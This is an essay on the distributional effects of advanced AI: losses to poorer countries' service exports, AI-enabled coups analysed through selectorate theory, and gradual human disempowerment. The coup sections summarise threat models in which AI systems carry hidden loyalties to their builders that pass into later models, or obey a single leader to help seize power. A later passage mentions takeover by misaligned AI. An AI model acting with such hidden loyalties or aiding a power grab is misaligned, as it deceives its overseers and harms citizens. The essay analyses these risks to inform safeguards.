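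Money sent home by migrants also links poor countries to rich ones. India received about $129 billion in 2024, and the United States was the largest source, partly because so many Indian engineers work there. Those payments would fall if American technology companies stopped hiring. Filipino nurses, cleaners and sailors do work that AI cannot yet do, and their pay might rise in the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, where manual workers gain. But Filipino nannies and cleaners would suffer if the professionals who employ them lost their jobs.

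Tax revenue can also move abroad, as it would from Italy in the Milan firm's case. Foreign companies own most Philippine call centres and already send their profits home, so the Philippines benefits mainly from the wages they pay in Manila and the tax their staff pay on purchases. It would lose both if AI replaced the staff. The AI company may not pay much tax in its own country either. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, point out that multinationals can assign their software and patents to subsidiaries in low-tax countries.

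### Insurance, debt and computing power

Three out of four people in low-income countries receive nothing from social protection schemes if they lose a job, according to the World Bank. Call-centre agents and programmers are formal employees, so they have more protection than most workers in their countries, but it is still limited. The Philippine system pays half of an insured salary for up to two months. India's main unemployment scheme has paid half of former wages for up to 90 days, but only to workers earning no more than 21,000 rupees a month, which excludes most programmers. Many Indian employees also have savings in a compulsory retirement fund.

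A government can send cash quickly if it already knows how to reach people. Togo started paying informal workers by mobile phone within weeks of the first COVID-19 restrictions, because mobile money was already widespread. India sent money to about 200 million women's bank accounts in 2020, but each payment was only 500 rupees (less than $7). Rwanda's savings scheme for informal workers took five years to reach 3 million savers.

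Debt limits how generous such payments can be. India's central government spends more than a third of its revenue on interest, compared with roughly a fifth for the US federal government, even though the United States owes more relative to its GDP. The poorest countries are in a worse position after a decade of shocks, with heavy debts and little investment, according to Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026).

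Countries could also replace lost exports by building their own AI services, but most would have to rent the computing power from companies in richer countries. Ordinary users face high prices too. *Artificial Intelligence for the few* applies a UN rule of thumb for broadband that a service is affordable if it costs no more than 2% of average income. ChatGPT's $20 monthly plan would then be affordable only where average income is at least $12,000 a year. The plan costs about 5% of average income in the Philippines and 9% in India. However, companies can charge less in poor countries, and in late 2025 OpenAI offered Indians a cheaper plan free for a year.

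### Rogoff's argument and the reply from cheap expertise

The economist Kenneth Rogoff (2026) argues in *Who are the likely winners and losers in the AI race?* that the vast majority of people left behind by AI will live outside the United States and the countries that supply the AI industry, such as South Korea, Japan and Taiwan. He thinks India's outsourcing industry could be among the hardest hit, although India's technical talent could also make it one of the winners.

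The claim about numbers is partly arithmetic, since only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States. Rogoff's more important point is that the US government could tax AI companies to support people who lose their jobs, whereas a country without such companies would have unemployed workers but "no windfall profits to redistribute".

Rogoff's division of the world is a little too simple. Low- and middle-income countries supply about a third of the world's exports of chips, electronics and other goods that AI needs, and China, Mexico and Malaysia supply the most among them. Rogoff himself expects Chile and Peru to gain from selling minerals. But few of these benefits would reach Malawi or call-centre agents in Cebu.

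The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) also expects poorer countries to fall behind. Its regional chief economist, Philip Schellekens, predicted "a new era of rising inequality between countries" after 50 years of narrowing gaps, according to Khaleej Times' *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns* (2025). The evidence is about how prepared countries are and doesn't show that they have already diverged. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that two-thirds of people in some rich countries use AI, compared with about 5% in many low-income countries. Still, nearly 70% of the world's 1.2 billion AI users at the time lived in developing countries.

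AI could slow poorer countries' progress in catching up with richer ones without reducing their incomes. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. Developing economies would still grow faster, but their lead would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. Since their populations also grow faster, their average incomes would catch up very slowly. Many of the people Rogoff describes as left behind might therefore suffer only a relative loss.

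Some people in poorer countries might gain a great deal from AI. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, calls it a "lifeline" for developing economies because small, cheap tools could bring medical care, teaching and farming advice to millions of people who now have little or none. In a village without a doctor, AI would not take a doctor's job, and even a mediocre diagnosis could be a large improvement.

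The evidence for this reply is promising but thin so far. AI tutoring has improved learning in several countries, but more than two-thirds of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable internet access. In health care, only 0.2% of published articles on AI measure whether it improves patients' health or the quality or efficiency of care. In a Kenyan trial, an AI adviser helped small business owners who were already doing well but made weaker businesses do worse, mainly because their owners followed generic advice that did not suit them.

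The people who benefit would also be different from those who lose out. Cheap expertise might get a farmer in Bihar better advice on pests in the same year that it puts an engineer in Bengaluru, who sells her expertise, out of work.

### Sharing AI revenue between countries

Several proposals would give poorer countries part of the income from AI. Irwin and colleagues suggest a token tax, a surcharge on the units of text a model processes. Governments would collect it where people use the AI, not where the company has its headquarters or computers. At a rate of 10%, Kenya would collect $2 when a Kenyan bought $20 of AI services. Cloud companies, which run the models, would check how much each AI company had sold.

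Taxing AI use would do little for a country that loses exports. If an American bank replaces its Manila agents with AI, the AI is used in the United States, so the American government would collect any tax. Irwin and colleagues would also exempt services that businesses buy from one another, to avoid discouraging investment, and that exemption would probably cover the bank.

The Philippines already has something similar for consumers, a 12% value-added tax on foreign digital services that took effect in June 2025. If 10 million Filipinos each paid $20 a month for AI, the tax would raise $288 million a year. That is less than 1% of the $32 billion that the outsourcing industry earned in 2024.

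A larger transfer would require AI companies or their home governments to give up money. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which companies would promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. It is easiest to get companies to make such a promise before anyone knows which of them will have to pay, but a foreign government would find it hard to enforce afterwards. Recent tax disputes are discouraging. India abolished its special taxes on foreign online businesses in 2024 and 2025 under pressure from the United States.

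### Local elites and informal workers

In poorer countries, professionals are both the main users of AI and the people whose jobs it threatens most. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) measures how concentrated the value of AI use is in a few occupations. Its index averages 0.4 to 0.5 in high-income countries but is close to 1 in developing ones, where nearly all the value comes from a small group of professionals. The paper uses data on Anthropic's model Claude, so it could miss people who use other chatbots. For example, 21% of Nigerian firms that keep mainly handwritten records use AI in some form.

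Exposed jobs are concentrated in richer households. In Senegal, 30% of workers in the richest fifth of households have exposed jobs, compared with 6% in the poorest fifth. Gmyrek and colleagues therefore think that AI could narrow some income gaps by lowering above-average incomes. This would not make the poor better off. AI could also close a route out of poverty, because office jobs helped many women in today's rich countries into paid work.

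People with large fortunes have more ways to protect themselves. The families whose companies rent office towers to Manila's call centres would lose income, and the shares held by the founders of Indian software firms would fall. But rich Filipinos can buy shares in American AI companies. Indian residents may send up to $250,000 a year abroad, which is plenty for a surgeon. Although that limit is very low for a billionaire, a billionaire's companies have other ways to invest overseas.

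Informal workers have almost no direct exposure to AI, but they have very little to fall back on. Many Manila agents work at night to match American office hours, and vendors sell them meals outside the towers. If the agents lose their jobs, a vendor loses her customers, and she has no employer to pay her severance and usually no unemployment insurance. An agent may be able to live with parents or look for work abroad. The vendor is therefore more likely to go hungry, even though the agent might lose a larger share of income.

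Officeholders keep their salaries when an export industry fails, but unemployed graduates can threaten their hold on power. In Bangladesh in 2024, students who objected to quotas for government jobs started the protests that drove Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina out of the country. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have tried to become centres for exported services. Youth unemployment exceeds 25 to 30% in some countries in their region and is highest among the educated. Their rulers therefore have reason to worry about losing these service jobs, even though only a small share of their people hold them.

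## An AI-enabled seizure of power and the fate of the elites outside it

The protesters who drove Sheikh Hasina out of Bangladesh succeeded after the army decided not to fire on them. Rulers depend on other people to carry out their orders, which is why generals, officials and business allies do well under most dictators. If AI could do their work, someone could take and keep power with far fewer of them, so a coup might ruin many people who would normally expect to profit from one.

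### Who could seize power with AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and robots that can replace soldiers. They think heads of state, military leaders and the heads of leading AI projects are the most likely to attempt a coup. Established democracies would be at risk too. Military coups are rare there because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be, but the loyalties of a robot army would depend on its designers and commanders.

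Davidson and his co-authors identify three risk factors, one of which is an AI workforce that openly obeys a single leader. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military AI put his orders first, and a frightened legislature might agree during a war. Human staff can refuse an illegal order, carry it out slowly or tell a journalist, and replacing them with such AI would remove those obstacles.

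AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an army or a ministry while serving someone else, most likely the head of the company that built them. Since companies use AI to build new AI, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next before any customer tested the product.

The third risk factor is exclusive access. Citing security, a few executives or officials might keep the most capable systems to themselves, which would give them better advice and hacking tools than anyone who might oppose them.

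In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains that most soldiers want to be on the winning side, so a minority can take power by convincing the rest that it has already won. He thinks a tenth of an army's AI systems could be enough for a coup if they obeyed the plotters and the others did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

Some well-paid professionals would lose their positions before any coup. In one of the Forethought scenarios, the head of a government AI project replaces his researchers with AI that obeys only him, which also removes the people best placed to notice what he is doing. Officers, legislators and judges lose their power when the coup succeeds. The leader's own helpers might be the last to lose theirs. Once AI could do their jobs too, he would have no practical reason to keep his promises to them.

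### Why rulers pay their supporters

Selectorate theory, developed by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, explains why the number of helpers matters. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow et al., 2001) defines two groups. The selectorate is everyone with some chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate consisted of 197 barons and the pope. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, the winning coalition was little more than his clan and an elite military force.

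A ruler can reward supporters with private goods, such as contracts and permission to take bribes, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as courts and clinics. Private goods are the cheaper way to keep 50 generals loyal, but they work poorly for pleasing 50 million voters because each voter's share would be tiny. Leaders who need many supporters therefore have more reason to govern well, even if they care only about staying in office.

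Supporters must also consider what would happen if they switched to a rival, who needs their help to take power but may prefer other people afterwards. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) models a supporter's chance of a lasting place under a new ruler as W/S, where W is the size of the winning coalition and S is the size of the selectorate.

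A simplified version shows what happens when W shrinks. Suppose that supporters care only about money, that the state has a budget of B a year, and that supporters value a payment next year at a fraction δ of the same payment now. The lowest yearly payment z that keeps a supporter loyal satisfies

z × [1 + (δ/(1 − δ)) × (1 − W/S)] = B/W.

The right side is the most that a rival could offer each supporter in the first year. The left side is the payment this year plus the value of keeping a certain place instead of gambling on a new one. Take an elite of 1,000 people, a budget of $1 billion and a δ of 0.9:

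| | Ruler needs 100 supporters | Ruler needs 10 supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Each elite member's chance of a place | 10% | 1% |
| Yearly payment to each supporter | $1.1 million | $10.1 million |
| Total cost to the ruler | $110 million | $101 million |

The smaller coalition saves the ruler little money. Most of what the 90 former supporters received goes to the ten who remain, because a rival could now offer each of them far more.

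The 100 original supporters would swap a safe $1.1 million a year for a one-in-ten chance of $10.1 million. The average payment is almost the same, but few people would accept that bet, especially if losing it might mean prison. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that rulers generally want to purge their coalitions and that supporters usually object, so a purge has to come as a surprise. On 22 July 1979, days after becoming president, Saddam Hussein gathered Iraq's leading officials and read out the names of 68 supposed plotters. Guards removed them from the room, the officials who had not been named cheered, and the regime later executed 22 of the 68.

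The 1% figure assumes that everyone in the elite has the same chance of a place in the coalition. In practice, a ruler's brother or chief engineer would have much better odds than a provincial banker. The figure also covers only the chance of getting a place, and people outside the coalition may still keep their money and their lives.

### A ruler who needs fewer people

AI could shrink the coalition a ruler needs by doing the work of soldiers, tax inspectors and factory managers. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on dictatorship, notes that competent subordinates are better able to betray a ruler. Many dictators therefore surround themselves with loyal people who are bad at their jobs. An AI system that was both capable and reliably obedient would remove the need to choose between competence and loyalty, and talented officials would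 lose the bargaining power that their talent gives them.

A ruler's income would also depend on fewer people. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested how governments respond to the threat of revolution. Governments with income that requires little work from citizens, such as oil revenue or foreign aid, tended to restrict public goods, including a free press and freedom of assembly, and to become more authoritarian. Those without it tended to provide more public goods and democratise. Davidson and his co-authors expect revenue from AI companies to work like oil revenue, because a government could collect it even if most citizens had no jobs.

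This argument has limits, because somebody would still have to maintain the data centres, obtain chips and check that the AI obeyed the right person. The engineers who did this work might become the new winning coalition, which would be small and extremely well paid. If the ruler needed nobody, selectorate theory would no longer predict whom he would reward. He might still keep friends and relatives in comfort, but he could withdraw that favour.

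### Dictators and their insiders

Rulers have good reason to fear their own elites. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Milan Svolik studied dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death or a constitutional procedure. In the 303 cases where he could establish the cause, insiders removed 205 dictators (68%) and popular uprisings removed 32. Another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

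Coups became less common well before AI could have affected them. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2014), in *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*, extended Svolik's data to 2012 and counted all the ways autocrats leave office. Coups fell from about half of exits in the 1960s and 1970s to less than 10% in the most recent decade, while revolts accounted for a quarter of exits in 2010–12. A ruler today might therefore want obedient machines as much to use against crowds as against his colleagues.

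Svolik argues that the threat of removal is the only effective check allies have on a dictator. Each time the dictator takes a little more power, his allies must decide whether to risk a rebellion. If they hesitate often enough, he becomes what Svolik calls an established autocrat, whom they can no longer threaten. Svolik thinks this seldom happens, because allies usually resist in time. AI could make it more common by letting a ruler replace his allies before they understand how much power they have lost.

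Joseph Stalin became an established autocrat without any such technology. In a 1956 speech to a closed session of the Soviet Communist Party, quoted in TIME's *KHRUSHCHEV'S DENUNCIATION OF STALIN*, his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, said that 1,108 of the 1,966 delegates to the party's 1934 congress had been arrested. He said that 98 of the 139 full and candidate members of the Central Committee elected by those delegates had been arrested and shot, mostly in 1937 and 1938.

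Soviet records list about 682,000 executions in those two years, mostly of peasants, members of ethnic minorities and other ordinary people. That is about one person in 240 in a population of about 162 million. The death rate on the Central Committee was about 70%, so its members were roughly 170 times as likely to be shot as the average Soviet citizen. High rank greatly reduced a person's chances of survival under Stalin, whereas it had improved them during the Black Death.

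The purge also opened jobs for younger officials. Stalin needed people to run the ministries and factories whose managers he had killed, so he promoted thousands of them, including the future leader Leonid Brezhnev. A ruler with capable AI could use it to do that work instead of promoting replacements.

### Taking property from rivals

In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia. He controlled the oil company Yukos and gave money to opposition parties. Police arrested him that October, and a court later convicted him of fraud and tax evasion. The government demanded enormous back taxes from Yukos and auctioned its main oil business to an unknown firm, which the state oil company Rosneft bought within days. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in custody before President Vladimir Putin pardoned him in 2013. He had lost well over 90% of a fortune once estimated at $15 billion, but he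 could still live comfortably abroad.

In November 2017 the Saudi government of Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman detained princes, ministers and businessmen at the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. It summoned 381 people, some only as witnesses. Among those held were Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, a famous investor, and Prince Miteb bin Abdullah, whom the king had just dismissed as commander of the National Guard. The government released most detainees after they agreed to hand over money, property or shares. It described the detentions as a campaign against corruption and valued the settlements at more than $100 billion, although it collected much less in cash. One detainee, a general, died in custody, and officials denied reports of physical abuse.

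The detainees' wealth helped them buy their freedom at a price the government set, but it had also helped make them targets. Khodorkovsky's money in foreign banks was more useful to him than his far larger holdings in Siberian oil fields.

The political scientist Michael Albertus, in *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015), found that autocrats have redistributed more land than democratic governments, typically when the landowners were a rival elite rather than part of the group that kept the ruler in power. After General Juan Velasco's 1968 coup in Peru, the military government broke up the great estates and eventually took nearly half of the country's private farmland. Few of the officers came from landowning families, and they carried out the reform without the kind of revolution that dispossessed landlords in Russia and China.

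The officers gave much of the land to Peruvian peasants, mostly through cooperatives, hoping to win their support. A ruler who needed neither the peasants' support nor their labour could have kept the estates. If a head of state seized power with AI, AI company owners would be in the landlords' position, because they would have property worth taking and the means to challenge him. If the head of an AI company seized power, the rivals would be the politicians and generals.

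### Owners who did well under dictators

Many business owners have prospered under dictators. General Augusto Pinochet, who ruled Chile from 1973 to 1990, returned hundreds of companies that the previous government had taken over. Research by González and Prem, described by Egorov and Sonin, found that firms with links to his regime were relatively unproductive but received favourable treatment. When these firms learned that the dictatorship would end, they expanded, earned higher profits and obtained more loans from the main state-owned bank, so many were probably well prepared for democracy. In Indonesia, the shares of companies connected to the dictator Suharto fell further than others on bad news about his health. Investors evidently thought his favour was worth a lot of money and would end with him.

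In 2000 Putin reportedly told Russia's leading businessmen that they could keep their companies if they stayed out of politics. Most did, and the number of Russian billionaires on the Forbes list rose from 17 in 2003 to 87 in 2008. But no court could enforce the bargain, and in 2025 the state confiscated Domodedovo, one of Moscow's main airports, from owners who were not known to oppose the government.

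Rulers also leave business owners alone so that they will invest. Egorov and Sonin point out that businesses produce less when they expect the state to take the proceeds. This protection would weaken if AI could manage a company as well as its owner, because a dictator could then confiscate the company without reducing its output.

On the other hand, a ruler might be rich enough to buy everyone off. If AI made the economy ten times as large, giving all citizens their old incomes would take a tenth of output. Paying 1,000 members of the elite $10 million a year each would cost $10 billion, or about 0.03% of current US GDP.

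Commenters on *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of research notes by Hadshar, disagree about whether a ruler would actually do so. One points out that Norway stayed democratic and shared its wealth after it found oil. Others reply that people with unchecked power have usually treated outsiders badly. Norway is weak evidence about a coup, because its voters could already remove a government that kept the oil money for itself.

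### What each group would lose

Elites left out of the new coalition could lose their offices at once. Their property would be at risk next, especially if they could use it to finance opposition. Their physical safety would depend on how dangerous the ruler thought they were, so a retired factory owner might be safer than a popular general with no money. Owners would have the best chance of escaping with some of what they had, since they could move assets and family abroad in advance, while an officer could not take an army unit into exile.

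Well-paid professionals are less likely to be targets, except for judges, journalists and AI researchers, whose work can obstruct a ruler. Others, such as dentists, would probably have more savings than ordinary citizens but otherwise share their fate.

Ordinary people have less money and rank to lose, but they would lose the leverage over their rulers that protects everything else they have. They could no longer vote a government out. Strikes would have little effect if AI could do the strikers' jobs, and a ruler who did not need their taxes would have less reason to provide hospitals or honest police. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) argues that automating labour threatens democracy more than automated armies or cheaper repression do. Democracy might therefore weaken even without a coup, as power slowly becomes more concentrated.

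How a country is governed can make a large difference to ordinary lives. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report that people in democracies live about 14 years longer than people in despotic societies. The gap is partly because democracies tend to be richer, so a coup in a rich country would not take 14 years off everyone's life. But the effects might grow over time. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023) finds that the longer leaders stay in power, the fewer public goods and freedoms they provide, and the fewer benefits in total. Private rewards, such as opportunities for corruption, make up a growing share of what remains. Davidson and his co-authors fear that AI could keep a ruler in power indefinitely.

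An excluded billionaire could therefore lose more than most citizens in absolute terms and still end up better off than they do, unless the ruler wants the billionaire dead. If the ruler takes most of the billionaire's fortune and closes the public hospitals, the billionaire can still pay for surgery in Switzerland with what is left, while a labourer with the same illness may die.

People in other countries would have no vote to lose and no place in the selectorate. After a coup in a small country, they might hardly notice, and their governments could impose sanctions or shelter exiles. The Forethought report gives more weight to a coup in the country with the most advanced AI, which in 2025 was the United States. Its new ruler might be able to dominate every other state. Foreign officeholders would then lose their independence, and foreign owners could lose whatever they had invested in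 the United States. Poorer countries that rented AI from American companies would depend on a ruler with no political reason to consider their interests. Exile would also protect rich refugees less, because the ruler could pressure any government that took them in.

### Whether elites would prevent a coup

Nearly all of today's elite would have reason to oppose a coup that gave each member a 1% chance of a place in the new regime. This gives Davidson and his co-authors hope. They argue that if nobody knows who would end up in control, even powerful people should want strong protections and could keep one another in check.

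Egorov and Sonin describe a model in which elites protect one another out of self-interest. For example, three politicians might have 3, 4 and 5 units of power. Any group with more than half of the total power can eliminate the rest, and no promise is binding. The politicians with 4 and 5 could eliminate the weakest, but the one with 5 could then eliminate the one with 4, who therefore refuses to take part. The same reasoning rules out every other pair. If exclusive access to AI raised the strongest politician's power from 5 to 8, he would outweigh the other two together and could remove them both.

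Elites would therefore have to act before one person became that strong. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) models a long competition in which closely matched rivals keep building power to avoid falling behind. Rivals who are far behind have less reason to try, since extra effort barely improves their chances. A company or ministry that had fallen years behind in AI might likewise stop competing with the leader and try to win his favour.

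Early opposition can also be irrational for each person acting alone. Suppose a coup has a 50% chance of success, and each of 1,000 members of the elite who openly opposes it lowers that chance by 0.05 percentage points. Each member has $100 million. If the coup succeeds, the ruler will take all of it from open opponents and half of it from everyone else. If everyone stays silent, each member has an expected loss of $25 million, while a lone opponent has an expected loss of nearly $50 million. If all 1,000 oppose the coup, it fails and nobody loses anything, but no one wants to be the first to oppose it.

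Hadshar gave further reasons for failure in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. AI might advance faster than courts and legislatures can respond. People might not know what the leading systems could do, or might mistake a permanent seizure of power for ordinary corruption. War or mass unemployment could distract them. Many members of the elite might also be growing so rich from AI that they saw no reason to object.

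Elites may also support a coup because they believe they will control its leader. In January 1933 the conservative politician Franz von Papen helped persuade Germany's president to appoint Adolf Hitler as chancellor, expecting that he and his allies could manage Hitler. In the summer of 1934 Hitler's men murdered two of Papen's close associates and Kurt von Schleicher, Hitler's predecessor as chancellor, and put Papen under house arrest.

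Elites who restrain a ruler may still do little for the public. According to an article in Fortune (2026), some autocracies become more violent after they open their economies because party officials and officers fear being displaced by newcomers, such as a rising business class, and a dictator who faces strong elites cannot risk losing their support. Such elites might block one-man rule but still accept a government of 50 families that ignored everyone else.

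Davidson and his co-authors therefore want safeguards in place before a crisis. They recommend that several independent companies supply military AI, that no single person control enough of it to stage a coup, and that legislatures as well as presidents have access to advanced systems. These rules would protect both excluded elites and ordinary citizens. But the argument that everyone should support them depends on nobody knowing who would win. A president who expects to command the army's AI, or the head of a company far ahead of its competitors, may think his chances are much better than 1%.

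## Gradual disempowerment: who loses influence first, and whether anyone keeps it

People could lose power to AI without anyone trying to take it from them. Companies, ministries and households might gradually hand over work to AI because it does the work better, until the economy and the state no longer depend on people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that everyone could lose influence this way, including billionaires and presidents. Its critics expect the process to stop earlier, with a few people controlling the AI and everyone else dependent on them.

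### Why institutions serve people

Economies, states and cultures give people at least some of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues attribute this partly to deliberate control, since people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more to the fact that institutions can't function without people. Firms pay wages because they need staff, and the staff spend those wages, so firms make what households want. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so even selfish ministers have a reason to run schools and avoid provoking a mutiny. Beliefs spread from person to person, so those that ruined their followers have usually died out with them.

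Von Knebel (2025), in *When We Are No Longer Needed*, similarly argues that democracy arose because elites needed educated workers and a strong army and feared unrest, so they reluctantly gave other people the vote.

AI could remove the need for people one task at a time. A company that waits for a manager to approve every purchase will lose business to one that lets its AI decide, so managers come under pressure to stop checking. People may keep their jobs for a while but still lose influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the people in those teams mostly accept the AI's judgement, important work could stop reflecting human values even while humans still approve it.

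Losing influence over one institution then weakens people's influence over the others. Companies that have replaced their staff with AI have more money for lobbying and advertising, and the laws they obtain let them replace more people. Remedies can also backfire. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, the payments replace lost wages, but people then depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes and so has less reason to care about them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden".

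### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer but have a shrinking share of influence over what happens. The paper's example is the Indigenous cultures of North America, which remain marginal in their countries even though their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, housing or basic freedoms, even though the economy around them is enormous.

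Competition for land could turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment. If an acre earns a landowner $1,000 a year from wheat and a data centre offers $5,000, the landowner will probably stop growing wheat. Once enough landowners do this, food becomes expensive, although medical advice and entertainment may cost almost nothing. A tenant on a fixed income then goes hungry, while the landowner earns five times as much as before and is threatened by the scarcity of land only if courts stop upholding property deeds.

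David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that such scarcity might come late. He can imagine a long period in which people live in luxury apartments on a small share of a fast-growing economy. The frightening phase would begin once the economy had doubled so many times that land or energy ran short. Using an acre to house a few people might then seem wasteful if the same resources could run millions of digital minds.

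### Oil money in Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Norway

Rentier states are countries that live largely on income from oil or similar sources. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that the governments of these countries tend to restrict public goods when they fear revolution. But rentier states vary greatly in how they treat ordinary people.

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocrat in power since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor while the president's small circle controlled the oil money.

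Despite their oil revenue, Oman's rulers spent little on their people's welfare until rebellion threatened their rule. In 1968 Sultan Said spent 75% of his budget on defence, 1.3% on health and 0.8% on education. He told British diplomats that Britain had lost India because it educated the people there. By 1970 rebels were gaining ground in the south, and a second movement had begun attacks elsewhere. Said's son Qaboos, who was convinced that only development would prevent a revolution, deposed him that July with British backing. The number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973.

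Eibl and Hertog then tested the pattern worldwide. Where an organised movement threatened to take over the central government of an oil-rich state, secondary school enrolment over the next 15 years was about 15 percentage points higher than in oil states without such a threat. Separatist rebellions did not have this effect, probably because schools do little to satisfy people who want their own country. Omanis whom the sultan did not need as workers gained schools and clinics because he feared they would join the rebels.

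Norway reached a better result without rebels. Oil provides about 30% of the state's revenue, and the fund that invests the proceeds is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, according to *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. Norway had a stable democracy, honest officials and a critical press before anyone found oil. Drago and Laine cite research in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

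Researchers disagree about whether resource-rich countries really tend to do worse than others, a pattern called the "resource curse". Most statistical studies link oil and minerals to worse health and education. But many of them compare countries with the same GDP per person, and oil itself raises GDP. Suppose a country with an income of $3,000 per person finds oil and jumps to $15,000. Its clinics improve, but they are still worse than those of a country that reached $15,000 through decades of manufacturing. Comparing the two will make oil look harmful, even though it made people healthier. A few studies that avoid this comparison find that resources improve people's lives on average.

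The two sides disagree partly because one measures relative loss and the other measures absolute loss. Even in Equatorial Guinea, far fewer children died in 2010 than in 1971, but the country could have saved many more with the money it had.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect on governments and companies in rich countries. They argue that powerful organisations look after people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. Under the "intelligence curse", organisations lose the incentive to invest in people once AI earns the money instead. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but a government that gained nothing from educated workers would have less reason to pay for schools.

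In 2022 taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine would treat a rise towards the share that Norway or Saudi Arabia gets from oil (about 75% for Saudi Arabia) as a sign that the curse was taking hold. Tax revenue alone would be a poor test, though, because a government that taxed AI companies heavily to support its citizens would show the same rise.

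Drago and Laine think the curse would be stronger than oil's. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and guard its palaces, and its rulers know that the oil will run out. AI could do both jobs and would not run out. They also doubt that people could repeat what happened in Oman, because AI surveillance and armed drones would make rebellion harder and a ruler could later withdraw any concessions.

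Eibl and Hertog give a reason to think concessions last. Once people have schools and clinics, closing them gives a ruler's opponents something to rally around. But this protects people only while the ruler has reason to fear opponents, and AI might remove that reason.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, raised the same worry in the letter *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*. He expects that the incentive to care for people will fade most in less democratic countries, many of which would also have few AI profits to share.

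Oil wealth has helped many rulers stay in power, including Obiang, who has governed Equatorial Guinea since 1979. Oil states are therefore good evidence that ordinary people can lose influence when a government stops needing their work. They can't show whether rulers would lose influence to AI too, because oil, unlike AI, can't give advice, draft laws or run companies.

### Davidson's objection

Tom Davidson, a co-author of the Forethought report on coups, accepts much of this argument for ordinary people but not for those at the top. He set out his objections in rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*.

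Davidson argues that when wages disappear, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Companies have no obvious reason to let AI systems keep what they earn. Even if companies did let them, anyone could copy a system cheaply, so competition would push its pay down towards the cost of running it. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50%. Income would become extremely concentrated, but people would still receive nearly all of it.

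Heads of government would also keep control, in his view, unless their AI was misaligned. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. If their AI was truthful, they could ask it whether they were about to lose power. They would be few enough to negotiate, and dealing with one another repeatedly would make agreements easier to keep.

After a couple of days' thought, Davidson guesses that all humans being disempowered even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If he is right, gradual disempowerment is mainly a slow route to rule by a few people, who could gain power without breaking a law.

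Duvenaud and Davidson disagree less than it seems. Duvenaud puts the chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70–80%, but he thinks the most likely course is a takeover by misaligned AI, either after people have gradually lost some influence or through a faster takeover before that happens. They disagree most about a world in which AI does what its developers want.

### Whether people at the top could keep real control

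Replying to Davidson in the comments on the notes, Kulveit argued that property rights need a state to enforce them, so owners' property is no more secure than their influence over the state. Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state. That is true, but the judges and police who enforce property rights today are people, and many have houses and pensions of their own, so they have a personal interest in protecting property.

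Small savers have a more immediate problem, because the companies whose shares rise most may not sell them to the public. *Capital in the 22nd Century* points out that the sultan of Oman can buy a direct stake in Elon Musk's company xAI, but an American can't do so through an ordinary workplace pension. This supports Davidson's view that wealth would become concentrated, but it isn't evidence that the very rich would lose out.

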